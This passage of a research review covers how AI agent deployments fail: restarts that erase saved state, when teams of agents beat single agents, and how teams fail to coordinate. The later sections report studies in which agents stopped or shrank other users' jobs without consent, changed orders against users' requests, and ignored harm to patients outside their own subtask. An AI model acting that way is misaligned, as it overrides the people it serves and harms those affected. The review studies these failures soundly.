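The researchers also examined office tasks that the lead agent had once solved and later failed. The agent stopped calling specialists it had used successfully before more often than it got distracted by new ones, which seldom happened. For example, a shop's agent might stop consulting the payments specialist after the shop adds one for deliveries.

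The best of several memory methods, which let agents learn from earlier runs, raised the pass rate on the office tasks from 30.2% to 38.6%. On Agents' Last Exam, however, most of the methods did no better than an agent without memory.

*EvoHarnessBench* only adds tools and doesn't test renaming or removing them. Those changes are probably more dangerous, given how badly some small models did in the household study after their tools were merged.

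### Restarts that erase the agent's work

Developers often package an agent as a container, a bundle of software and files that a platform such as Docker or Kubernetes can start, stop and replace. The platform treats containers as disposable, so a routine update deletes the old one along with any files saved inside it. But agent frameworks such as LangGraph rely on saved state persisting so that they can keep conversations between requests, pause a run until a person approves the next action, and resume interrupted work.

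In *Built to Remember, Shipped to Forget*, Mastouri, Ksontini and Barrak (2026) used the official documentation of LangGraph and three container platforms to derive 14 requirements that a deployment must meet for an agent to keep working through ordinary restarts, updates and crashes. Only four concern saved state. The others include finishing work before a shutdown and avoiding repeated actions afterwards.

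They then inspected the code and deployment files of 433 open-source agents. The table gives some of the results, counting only the agents they could assess on each point.

| What should happen | Systems assessed | Share that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Saved state survives a restart | 265 | 37.4% |
| Saved state survives replacement of the container | 265 | 41.5% |
| A run waiting for a person's approval survives a restart | 56 | 41.1% |
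| Running work has time to finish before a shutdown | 8 | 100% |
| The server restarts after a crash | 7 | 85.7% |
| Paid or temporary outside resources close after a sudden stop | 22 | 63.6% |

The shutdown failures happen because LangGraph's production server gives running work up to 180 seconds to finish, but Docker by default kills the process after 10. Saving state doesn't guarantee that work continues. Of 61 systems that run agents in the background, 54 had no way to resume an interrupted run. Of all the systems inspected, 6% put every user into the same conversation.

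To check these findings, the researchers ran 12 of the systems and deliberately restarted, replaced or killed them. Of 16 failures they had predicted from the files, 14 occurred. The two exceptions came from one system, whose prebuilt container image included safeguards that its public files didn't show. The systems they expected to pass did so in all seven conclusive tests.

Recovering from an interruption can cause new problems. When LangGraph's server resumed interrupted runs, it repeated the step that was interrupted. If that step was a refund, and the payment had gone through just before the interruption, the customer could receive the money twice. Another system couldn't resume at all, and resubmitting the request repeated every model call. A more capable model would not prevent either problem, because both arise in the surrounding software.

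Developers often repair these faults only in part. Mastouri and colleagues searched 39,261 code changes and problem reports and identified 122 repairs, of which 66% fully solved the problem. Repairs to saved state were complete most often, in 32 of 39 cases, because developers can usually move the data to permanent storage. Only 2 of 13 repairs to shutdown gave the agent enough time to finish its work. The other 11 instructed it to finish but kept the 10-second limit. Eight of the 23 repairs for interrupted runs only reported the interruption.

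These proportions describe public LangGraph projects with at least ten GitHub stars, some of which may have few real users. Companies with experienced operations staff may do better, and most of the teams interviewed for *Measuring Agents in Production* wrote their own harnesses. The conflict would still affect any agent that keeps important state in a disposable container.

### How well do the defences work?

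Restart failures have the best-tested defence. A deployer can check the agent's configuration and then kill the agent mid-task, as Mastouri and colleagues did, to see what it loses or repeats. The deployer can also prevent double refunds by attaching a unique number to each payment, so that the payment service ignores repeats. The study measures how well the checks find faults, but not how many live failures they prevent.

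The evidence for the other causes is mostly testimony and incident reports. The teams with legacy models use pinning, which means staying on a fixed model version. Pinning gives a deployer time to adapt its prompts before an upgrade, but it can't prevent a fault in how the provider serves the model. Anyone who had pinned Sonnet 4 in August 2025 was still exposed to the misrouted requests.

Before an upgrade, a deployer can also replay recorded traffic by sending old requests to the new version and comparing the results. This tests the new version on real customer work. Replay is harder with agents because a recorded tool result is useful only while the new version makes the same calls as the old one. Once it makes a different call, the deployer needs a simulated tool to respond, because the test must not issue real refunds. The closest measured evidence comes from Anthropic, whose broader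 tests found the 3% drop that its usual tests had missed. This is a single case, and it supports broader testing more than it supports replay.

In a staged release, a small share of users receives the new version first. This limits the harm from a bad change, but small declines take time to detect. Suppose a shop handles 3,000 requests a day and sends 5% of them to the new version. If success falls from 80% to 77%, the shop would have to check every result for about eleven days to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. Anthropic was already releasing changes to small groups first in 2025, and the faults still got through. After the 2026 incident, it promised longer trial periods and more gradual releases, but it hasn't published figures on how well they work.

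Continuous evaluation repeats tests on the live system. It could have caught the misrouted requests, because the misrouting depended on how live traffic reached the servers. After the 2025 incident, Anthropic promised to adopt it. Speakers at a webinar covered in InfoQ's *AI in Production* (2026) also recommend it, based on experience rather than controlled trials. It may be hard for many deployers to adopt, since most teams in *Measuring Agents in Production* had no benchmark to run. They relied on user feedback, production monitoring and A/B tests, which compare two versions on live users.

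User reports were essential in both of Anthropic's incidents, but a deployer can also look for changes in an agent's behaviour without knowing the right answer to each task. During the 2026 incident, Stella Laurenzo, a Claude Code user, analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that the agent had shifted from studying the code first to editing it first. InfoQ notes that Anthropic's account doesn't confirm every claim in her audit, though the symptoms match closely. A shop could similarly track how often its refund agent looks up an order before issuing a refund.

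## When does adding more agents help, and when does it make results worse?

Adding agents tends to help when a job splits into independent parts, or when a program can easily pick the best of many attempts. It tends to hurt when each step depends on the one before, because the agents then put effort into passing on information that a single agent would already have. The most detailed comparisons use teams of three or four agents. Some far larger teams have succeeded, mostly at work that a computer can check.

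### What a team gains and loses

Suppose a shop wants to know why its refunds doubled last month. A single agent would read the order records, then the courier's reports, then the complaints. Three agents could read them at the same time, and a fourth could compare their findings and catch mistakes.

The time saved depends on how much of the work the agents can do in parallel. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language model teams as distributed systems*, treat a team of language models like a network of computers and report that the same laws describe how both scale. The best-known law of this kind is Amdahl's. If n workers can share a fraction f of a job and the rest has to happen in order, the team is faster than one worker by a factor of at most

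1 / ((1 − f) + f / n)

If 80% of a job can be split among agents (f = 80%), five agents finish at most 2.8 times as fast as one, and twenty agents at most 4.2 times as fast. No team can be more than five times as fast, because the remaining fifth of the job takes just as long however many agents there are.

Agents in a team also lose information because they have to summarise their work for each other in messages, whereas a single agent has its own earlier work in its prompt. For example, if one agent reads a courier's reports and another reads customer complaints, the first might mention late deliveries but leave out that they all came from one depot, which the second needed to know. A fixed token budget makes this worse. If three agents split 30,000 tokens equally, each has 10,000 and must use some of them to read and write messages.

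### Four ways to arrange a team

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study from Google and MIT, compared a single agent with four kinds of agent team.

| Arrangement | Who exchanges messages | Team in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Nobody; a final step joins the outputs together | Three agents |
| Centralised | Each worker with an orchestrator | Three workers and an orchestrator, up to five rounds |
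| Decentralised | Every agent with every other | Three agents, three rounds of debate |
| Hybrid | Each worker with an orchestrator, and some workers with each other | As centralised, with limited messages between workers |

The independent team is a weak version of the idea. Its final step puts the three outputs side by side without comparing them or taking a vote, so it can't correct errors.

If every agent in a team of n can message every other, the team has n(n − 1)/2 channels, which is 10 for five agents, 190 for twenty and 499,500 for a thousand. A centralised team needs only one channel per worker, but its orchestrator has to read what every worker sends.

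These figures count the channels a team could use, and token consumption depends on how many it actually uses. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that token consumption rose with the square of the number of agents. But in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026), teams with fixed roles used only 11.8% more tokens when they grew from 8 to 64 agents.

### Results on six benchmarks

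The 2026 version of Kim, Gu and colleagues' study covers 260 configurations, each combining a model, a benchmark and an arrangement of agents. The models range from Gemini 2.0 Flash to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Every arrangement used the same prompts and tools, and the researchers aimed to match total computation by giving the single agent more rounds of reasoning than each team member. The table shows how the best and worst teams compared with a single agent, averaged over models.

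| Benchmark | Task | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9% | Centralised, +80.8% | Independent, +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding facts across websites | 31.8% | Decentralised, +9.2% | Independent, −35% |
| WorkBench | Office work | 62.9% | Decentralised, +5.6% | Independent, −11% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 34.4% | Independent, +1.7% | Centralised, −19.2% |
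| SWE-bench Verified | Software repairs | 52.2% | Hybrid, −2.1% | Independent, −14.9% |
| PlanCraft | Making items in Minecraft | 56.8% | Hybrid, −39.1% | Independent, −70.0% |

Centralised teams of agents raised accuracy on financial analysis from 34.9% to 63.1%, while independent teams lowered it on PlanCraft from 56.8% to 17.0%. Across all benchmarks and arrangements, using a team lowered results by an average of 0.3% in relative terms.

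The traces suggest why the results differ so much. On a question about a merger, a single agent searched the news and then the company's filings, but covered too few aspects of the question. In a centralised team, one agent covered news and regulation, another covered filings, and a third covered the effect on operations. The orchestrator then combined their findings.

Making a wall in PlanCraft takes three steps: look up the recipe, put six blocks of stone on the grid and craft the item. A team of agents assigned the recipe lookup to one agent and the inventory check to another, although the lookup is instant and every agent could already see the inventory. Only the third agent did anything useful, and the messages between agents used up tokens it needed for planning.

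The token budgets may not have been equal. Kim, Gu and colleagues report an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt for every arrangement. But centralised teams succeeded about as often as single agents overall (46.3% against 46.6%) with less than a third as many successes per token, which implies they used about three times as many tokens. If teams did have larger budgets, the evidence is stronger where they did worse than single agents and weaker where they did better.

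### The 45% rule

The study's most practical result is a rule of thumb that adding agents tends not to help once a single agent gets more than about 45% of tasks right. The proposed reason is that a capable agent leaves less room for improvement, while the overhead of coordination stays the same.

The rule comes from a regression, a statistical model that predicts success rates from properties such as the model's general capability, the number of tools and the accuracy of a single agent. Leaving aside a smaller term for duplicated work, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

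0.040 − 0.236 × P

where P is how far the single agent's accuracy lies above the average, in standard deviations. The effect reaches zero when P is 0.040 / 0.236, or 0.17, which Kim, Gu and colleagues convert to an accuracy of about 45%.

Some results support the rule. It correctly predicted whether the best team would beat the single agent in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. Results from three newer models on BrowseComp-Plus also fit the rule. GPT-5.2 scored 45% alone and 48% in its best team, while Gemini 3.0 Pro rose from 36% to 50% and Gemini 3.0 Flash from 34% to 48%.

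However, the threshold could be well above or below 45%. The 95% confidence interval for the first number, 0.040, runs from −0.074 to 0.155. The second number is significant in the basic analysis (p = 0.004), but not when the analysis allows for similarities among results from the same benchmark (p = 0.105).

Kim, Gu and colleagues still say their most robust finding is that teams help less on tasks a single agent does well, because single-agent accuracy remains a significant predictor by itself. But its coefficient is positive, which shows that systems of every kind do better on those tasks. It doesn't show that teams help less on them.

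The 15 correct predictions are weaker evidence than they look. Each score comes from only 20 tasks and has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. An unlucky run by the single agent makes its accuracy look low and the team seem helpful, while a lucky run does the opposite. In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, Yang and Shi (2026) prove that this noise makes gains appear to shrink as single-agent accuracy rises, even if there is no real relationship. When the effect was real in their simulations, a test of that size got 15 of 16 predictions right only 4% of the time, so luck probably contributed to the result.

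### A test with simulated customers

Yang and Shi also tested the rule in about 7,950 simulated conversations on τ²-bench, a newer version of the customer-service benchmark τ-bench. They registered their plan in advance. In their centralised team, an orchestrator talked to the customer, a database agent made the tool calls and an advisor answered questions about policy. The team could write up to four times as many tokens as a fairly long single-agent conversation required.

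The team did worse than a single agent in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and domain that passed the technical checks, and tied in the remaining one. On average, its success rate was 28 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 12 to 44). The next table gives some of the success rates in percent.

| Model | Domain | Single agent | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | Telecom | 32.7 | 19.3 |
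| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Telecom | 34.0 | 12.0 |
| GPT-5 nano | Airline | 42.7 | 45.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | Retail | 76.0 | 48.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Telecom | 91.3 | 10.7 |

Single-agent accuracy was clearly below 45% only in the first two rows. The rule predicts that a team would help in those cases, but the team scored 13 and 22 points lower than the single agent.

A design fault explains at least some of these losses. Only the database agent had the tool schemas, so many of the orchestrator's orders were unusable. Of its orders to change the database, 13% named a tool that didn't exist, and the database agent carried out only 25% exactly as written. Giving the orchestrator the schemas raised the 25% to 72% in a trial with 18 orders, but Yang and Shi didn't rerun the full experiment with this change. The fault is an example of context lost between agents, since a single agent has the policy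 and the schemas in the same prompt, but a better-designed team might have done much better.

Many team conversations also ran out of tokens, including 68% of those in the last row. Without a token limit, the team at best matched the single agent but wrote 5.5 times as many tokens. Using the team made no measurable difference to the number of wrong database changes, even though preventing them is the main reason a shop might want a policy advisor.

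The results also depended on the simulated customer. When Yang and Shi tested GPT-5 nano in the airline domain with the benchmark's usual simulator, the near-tie between the team and the single agent became a 10-point gain for the team. They couldn't establish whether teams help less as single agents improve, because the results varied so much between models and domains.

### Do tools and turns limit team size?

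Kim, Gu and colleagues also conclude that teams do worse on tasks with many tools, because splitting the budget leaves each agent with too few tokens to use the tools well. The evidence for this is weak. Decentralised teams gained 5.6% on WorkBench, which has the most tools (16), while centralised teams lost 19.2% on Terminal-Bench, which has only two.

The conclusion rests on a regression term that multiplies the number of tools by efficiency, which is the success rate divided by the relative number of turns (rounds of reasoning and response). Single agents are the most efficient, scoring 0.466 against 0.074 for hybrid teams. The term's coefficient is −0.096, which, taken at face value, means that extra tools hurt efficient systems more than inefficient ones. That would favour teams. The term also stops being significant when the analysis allows for similarities within each benchmark (p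 = 0.205).

The number of turns clearly rises in a team. Single agents averaged 7.2 turns per task, independent teams 11.4, decentralised teams 26.1, centralised teams 27.7 and hybrid teams 44.3. Kim, Gu and colleagues fitted a curve to these averages:

turns = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

The curve predicts 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten. The researchers infer that, on a fixed budget, each agent has too little left for reasoning once a team exceeds three or four. But the main experiments included no teams larger than that. Three agents also took more than twice as many turns when they debated as when they worked independently, so the curve reflects how the agents were arranged as well as how many there were.

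In a smaller test with up to nine agents, teams of Gemini 2.0 Flash agents did best with seven, which doesn't support a fixed limit of three or four. Decentralised teams of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model, peaked with fewer agents, and its centralised teams gained little beyond five.

The full regression explains about 37% of the variance in success rates for configurations that weren't used to fit it. A simpler version that uses only the model's capability, the number of tools and the number of agents explains 36%. Including measures of coordination, such as how many messages the agents send and how much work they duplicate, therefore barely improves the predictions.

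The regression predicts which arrangement will work best more reliably than it predicts success rates. It correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87% of the configurations left out of the fit, compared with 20% for a random choice. This accuracy may not extend to new models. For GPT-5.2 and the two Gemini 3.0 models, it always predicted that a hybrid team would do best, but hybrid teams scored 39% to 44%, while the best teams scored 48% to 50%.

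### Do unchecked teams multiply errors by 17?

A much-quoted result of the study is that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures are estimates, made from the tokens in traces, of how much extra work coordination failures cause. They don't measure the increase in failed tasks, which could not be seventeenfold because single agents already failed 53.4% of tasks. Independent teams failed 63.0%, or 1.18 times as many, and centralised teams failed 53.7%.

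Error amplification also didn't predict success in the regression, either alone (p = 0.658) or in combination with the number of tools (p = 0.332). It was significant only in combination with single-agent accuracy (p = 0.022). Kim, Gu and colleagues used the same amplification figure for an arrangement on all six benchmarks, so the regression can't separate the effect of amplification from other differences between the arrangements.

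Unchecked errors add up across a team's subtasks in the same way as over one agent's steps. If any of n subtasks can spoil the result and each fails independently with probability p, the job fails with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose a job has five subtasks and fails if any of them fails. If each subtask independently fails 5% of the time, the job fails 23% of the time, about 4.5 times as often as one subtask. Even if the failures aren't independent, the job's failure rate can't exceed the number of subtasks times the failure rate of each. Three agents with one subtask each can therefore make failure at most three times as likely as it is for one subtask.

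The formula also applies to a single agent, which would have to do all five subtasks itself. If it also gets 5% of them wrong, it fails as often as the team. Whether a team is more reliable therefore depends on how dividing the work changes p, the error rate per subtask. If poor handovers raise p to 8%, the job fails 34% of the time. If a checker catches and fixes four in five errors, p falls from 5% to 1% and the job fails only 5% of the time.

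Several agents can also do the same subtask and vote on the answer. Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) at Lyzr, which sells agent software, calculate in *The Six Sigma Agent* that if five agents each have a 5% chance of error, the majority is wrong about 0.1% of the time. The calculation assumes that the agents err independently, but copies of one model often misread a request in the same way. If 1% of requests mislead every copy, voting can't bring the error rate below 1%.

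*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a way to use a small pilot to estimate how many agents in a team add independent evidence. A deployer could use it to check whether more voters would help before paying for them.

### Teams of dozens to a thousand

Developers had good results with smaller teams in 2025. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) notes that OpenAI's multi-agent group contributed to the company's gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and that Grok 4 Heavy runs several agents in parallel on the same task. Anthropic's research system, a centralised team, beat a single Claude Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on internal tests, according to Glasp's *Agents as Teammates*. But Yang and Shi note that the systems in industry reports of such large gains use many times the tokens of a single agent, so the reports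 don't show how much of the gain comes from coordination.

In *Agensh*, a 2026 study from Microsoft Research, Zhan, Song and colleagues ran much larger teams, of up to 1,024 agents, without an orchestrator. Each agent chose its own subtask, announced it on a shared board, merged its code into a common store and then chose another subtask. The agents had six hours to rebuild a large program, such as the media converter FFmpeg, from scratch. They could run the original program but not read its code.

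| Agents | Hidden tests passed, five programs | Hidden tests passed, pandoc only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.3% | 33.9% |
| 8 | 20.7% | – |
| 32 | 26.5% | – |
| 128 | 28.8% | 50.9% |
| 1,024 | – | 55.1% |

Larger teams were also faster. On pandoc, a document converter, 128 agents passed 30% of the tests within half an hour, while a single agent hadn't done so after two hours. The agents also caught some of each other's mistakes. In a team of 32, several agents approved a change, but after another agent found a case where it failed, they withdrew their approval until its author fixed it.

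Every team had the same time limit, but larger teams used more computation. Judging by when the agents started, the 1,024 agents had about 800 times as much total working time as the single agent, for a gain of 21 percentage points. That gain is useful to someone with a deadline and a large budget, but it doesn't show that coordination works better than using the same amount of computation another way, such as running many separate attempts and keeping the best.

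*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared different ways of using 100 agents on 12 long tasks, including formal proofs and code for graphics chips. Ten separate teams of ten, with the best team's result kept, beat 100 separate agents on 10 of the 12 tasks. They also beat one team of 100 on all four tasks where the researchers tested a team that large. Collaboration therefore helped, but beyond a certain team size, it was better to add more teams than to make one team bigger.

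Like pass@k, the method assumes that something can pick out the best attempt, so it doesn't suit an unattended refund agent.

Formal mathematics suits large teams of agents because a computer can check every step. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how 1,000 agents running an early version of that model reproduced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of agents had completed the first such proof, which Anthropic published in September 2026. The later run shows that 1,000 agents can finish a very hard job, but it doesn't show that the job needs that many.

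In other experiments, adding agents made little difference or made results worse. In *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, teams of GPT-4.1-mini agents scored 0.964 for quality with 64 agents and 0.967 with 256, and about 45% of the agents in the largest team chose to do nothing. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), an efficiency score for groups of GPT-5 mini agents fell from 95.1% to 30.3% when the group grew from 10 to 20. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* found that results typically rose and then fell as a team grew, but accuracy in logical reasoning was substantially lower with eight agents than with one.

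Three controlled studies held different things constant, and none matched computation between a single agent and a team of hundreds. Kim, Gu and colleagues tried to match computation, but their main teams had three workers and their largest had nine. Wang and colleagues reached 100 agents, using the same number for each method, but tested only four tasks. Zhan and colleagues reached 1,024 agents with equal time, but tested only one program. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) acknowledges "a lot of uncertainty" about how agents interact at scale.

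### Company deployments

Some companies report using dozens or hundreds of agents. DBS Bank uses chains of 70 to 80 specialised agents to help prepare credit memos, with people responsible for the final analysis, and AGCO, a farm machinery maker, has several hundred agents in production (Lorica, 2026, *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments*). Lorica warns that most published results come from vendors or the companies using the agents.

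Neither example includes error rates or a comparison with a simpler system. The bank's chain might be more accurate than a single agent, or its staff might be correcting many mistakes. AGCO's figure may not describe agents working as a team. About 2,000 of its employees belong to a community that builds AI tools, so many of its agents probably do separate jobs without communicating.

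## In what ways do teams of agents fail to work together?

Teams of agents fail when one agent lacks information that another has, when the agents agree too early on a wrong answer, or when each does its own part but none checks the combined result. Agents that serve different users can also undo each other's work. Researchers have found remedies for most of these failures, but one that works in one kind of team may not help in another.

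### The MAST taxonomy

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents the best-known catalogue of these failures, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). The researchers read 150 traces from five frameworks (software packages for building agent teams) and grouped the problems they found. They then applied the taxonomy to seven frameworks and more than 200 tasks.

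Annotators tested the definitions by independently labelling 15 traces. Their agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. They revised the definitions as they went, so people new to the taxonomy might agree less often.

The table lists the 14 failure modes and their shares of all the failures found.

| Group | Failure mode | What happens | Share |
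|---|---|---|---|
| System design (42%) | Disobeying the task | The result breaks a stated requirement | 11% |
| | Disobeying a role | An agent does another agent's job | 0.5% |
| | Repeating steps | An agent redoes finished work | 17% |
| | Losing history | An agent loses track of recent messages | 3% |
| | Not knowing when to stop | The team carries on after finishing | 10% |
| Misalignment between agents (37%) | Conversation reset | The discussion restarts and loses its progress | 2% |
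| | Not asking for clarification | An agent acts on unclear information | 12% |
| | Derailment | The team drifts away from the task | 7% |
| | Withholding information | An agent doesn't pass on something important | 2% |
| | Ignoring input | An agent disregards what another told it | 0.2% |
| | Mismatch of reasoning and action | An agent does something other than what it reasoned it should do | 14% |
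| Verification (21%) | Stopping too early | The team ends before the task is complete | 8% |
| | Missing or incomplete checks | Errors pass because nobody looked for them | 7% |
| | Incorrect checks | A check approves a wrong result | 7% |

In one trace from the design group, a user asked ChatDev, a framework that simulates a software company, for a chess game. Players were supposed to type moves in standard notation, such as "Qd4", but the finished game accepted only pairs of coordinates.

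In one trace, a phone agent learned that the username for a login had to be a phone number but withheld this from the supervisor agent. The supervisor kept supplying the wrong username until the task failed.

Agents can also verify each other's work poorly. One reviewing agent confirmed that a chess program compiled but never ran it or compared it with the rules of chess, so the program still had bugs.

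In the MAST study, Cemri and colleagues report that multi-agent systems failed between 41% and 86.7% of the time on benchmark tasks, using models that are now old. These rates don't show how often live systems fail, but they are often misquoted. For example, *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) cites the study for the claim that such systems "fail in production at rates between 41% and 87%".

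Some of the failure modes in MAST also occur in single agents. Jha, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, used MAST to study single agents that diagnose faults in IT systems. Claude Opus 4.5 abandoned its stated plan in more than half of cases, and GPT-OSS-120B had a tool-call repetition rate of about 12%. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), a taxonomy for agents that work for different owners, leaves out repeated steps on the assumption that they arise only when agents share a process. The single-agent results suggest that they can also arise when an agent works alone.

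### Do successful teams make the same mistakes?

A list of mistakes from failed runs doesn't show which ones caused the failures, because successful runs may contain the same mistakes. A refund agent that looks up the same order twice wastes money but can still issue the right refund. Repeated steps are the most common failure mode in MAST, but their frequency is weak evidence of how much harm they do.

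In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for debates. Teams of three, five or seven agents answered questions in subjects such as medicine, finance and ethics, or wrote code. Each agent first answered alone. It then saw the others' answers and reasons and could change its own, usually for up to five rounds. The models were open and had 3 to 120 billion parameters.

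Of 7,300 runs, 3,543 ended with a wrong answer, and 3,211 of those lasted more than one round. The researchers catalogued the errors in these 3,211 runs and compared the non-coding runs with 500 successful debates. At least one error appeared in 91% of the successful debates.

| Type of error | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Use of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
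| Coordination | 14% | 53% |
| Reaching a decision | 51% | 93% |
| of which: agreeing too early | 20% | 71% |
| Recovering from a mistake | 37% | 94% |
| of which: keeping a wrong interpretation | 8% | 60% |

Pitre and colleagues conclude that failed teams differ from successful ones mainly in how they handle mistakes. Counting errors only in failed runs would have made reasoning errors look like an important cause of failure.

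The large differences lower in the table are less convincing. A team that keeps a wrong interpretation to the end will usually give a wrong answer, so that error is partly another name for failure. The labelling also differed, because the model that labelled the failed debates had access to the outcome and the one that labelled the successful debates did not.

A smaller test in the same study avoided the second problem. A model labelled 304 debates, half of them successful, without access to the outcomes. Of the 134 it labelled as having early agreement, about half succeeded. Early agreement may therefore be much less harmful than it appears in the table.

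### When discussion silences a correct agent

Debate can also make a team discard a correct answer. In Pitre and colleagues' study, agents in a correct minority changed the final answer in 5.8% of debates and failed to in 13.5%, so they lost about 70% of the debates in which a minority was correct. On ethics questions, they succeeded in 1.9% of debates and failed in 28.8%. The researchers also cite a 2025 study by Wynn, Satija and Hadfield in which agents abandoned correct answers after reading their peers' responses, which lowered accuracy.

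Even so, debate usually beat a simple vote on the first-round answers. Across six sets of questions, 20.7% of debates corrected a wrong first-round majority and 3.6% overturned a correct one, a net gain of 17 percentage points. The only net loss was 9 points, on ethics questions.

More than half of medical debates recovered from a wrong first majority, but a correct minority caused the recovery in only 0.4% of them. The agents could look up passages in medical textbooks, which probably explains most of the improvement. In a controlled comparison on questions that require combining several documents, access to the documents cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%. Increasing the team from three to seven agents did not significantly improve results, and the larger teams suppressed correct minorities more often. Debate seems most useful when the agents can consult evidence that settles the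 disagreement.

### When no agent checks the whole

People are less likely to help in an emergency when others are present, an effect psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested whether something similar happens in teams of agents that share a goal.

Five Claude models were asked to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis.

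It was impossible to meet both goals. Catching 27 of the 28 cases costs at least $1,445 per patient. A program that stays within the budget can treat only 14 patients, so it misses at least half of the cases.

In one arrangement, a single agent built the whole program. In the other, a project manager divided the work among eight coders, who couldn't message each other. Each model ran each arrangement about 30 times. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the share of sepsis cases caught by the team's program was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

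The programs that missed more sepsis cases also cost less, so the teams did worse only if catching sepsis matters more than the budget. Srinivasan and colleagues used the single agent's choice as the standard because it shows how the model resolves this conflict when it is given the whole problem.

Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. To find the cause, the researchers had another model read the traces and record whether any agent tested the complete program, noticed that it harmed patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did these things less often. Coders who noticed a problem outside their own part of the program sometimes ignored it or left it to someone else. After the researchers accounted for the three behaviours, the difference was 4 points and no longer statistically significant.

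This analysis may overstate the role of diffused responsibility, because the model that labelled the traces was given the number of cases each program had missed. The explanation was also weaker in a second task, building a program to recommend news articles. Teams' programs recommended more misinformation, but the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7. The experiments with a safety lead, described below, are better evidence because the researchers changed who was responsible and measured the result.

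### When agents serve different users

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied teams of agents with different goals, in which each agent served a different user and the users competed for something scarce. It compared these teams with a coordinator, a single agent that served every user. The study tested up to five models in 77 scenarios, normally running each arrangement 20 times per scenario.

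The table shows average scores in percent for two Claude models in three of the four settings. The agents in these teams could message each other.

| Setting | Score | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers share a computing budget | Value of finished work, relative to the best possible | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Programmers share machines for testing code | Value of changes released on time, relative to the best possible | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
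| Urgent patients contact a full clinic | Patient seen in time and the displaced patient rebooked | 84 | 71 | 74 | 65 |

In the fourth setting, groups ordered food or booked trips together, and one user made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the team.

The teams failed for different reasons in each setting. In the one where researchers shared a computing budget, many agents never acted. As teams grew from four to sixteen agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. Some agents also stopped or shrank other users' jobs without those users' agreement. The GPT and Qwen models did this an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, Sonnet 5 did it 0.59 times, and Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher overall, so it helped the group but hurt those users.

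At the clinic, missing information explained only some of the failures. When a patient's details arrived over several calls, at least one agent eventually had every relevant fact in 80% of the cases that Opus 5 teams missed. The agents often booked a later appointment to avoid displacing a routine one. Opus 5 teams did better when their agents couldn't message each other and relied on the shared calendar and patient notes (81.0%, against 69.5% with messaging).

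The group orders failed mostly because of timing. The agent that placed the order was sent the request in 94–99% of runs, but received it before ordering in only 47–67%. Agents also changed the order against the user's request in 65–77% of runs.

Only the coordinator saw every request, so these gaps reflect both the splitting of information among agents and the agents' conflicting goals. Users who don't want to share their information with one agent may have to accept some of the loss from splitting it.

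### Broken messages in a production project

*AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes twelve weeks in which agents worked on Amazon's book recommendations. The agents repeatedly changed a machine-learning program, ran it and kept changes that improved the results. The experiments ran at production scale, but the resulting models had not yet passed tests on live customers.

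One failure in a single-agent system is easy to mistake for a coordination failure. Eleven consecutive attempts in one run failed before a person stepped in. The agent had produced ten times as much output as before, and the scoring program couldn't finish within its ten-minute limit.

A second system did have a coordination failure. A reviewer was supposed to describe bugs to the agent that wrote the code, but it returned 14 consecutive replies in an unreadable format. The coding agent also put the same forbidden operation back into its code six times. Such mistakes wasted a lot of time because each attempt on this system took between 9 and 19 hours.

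The Amazon researchers replaced the reviewer with an agent that corrected the code itself. It fixed 14 bugs on first use, and none of the project's later attempts failed because of miscommunication between agents. There was no control group, but the change eliminated a message that could have been badly formatted.

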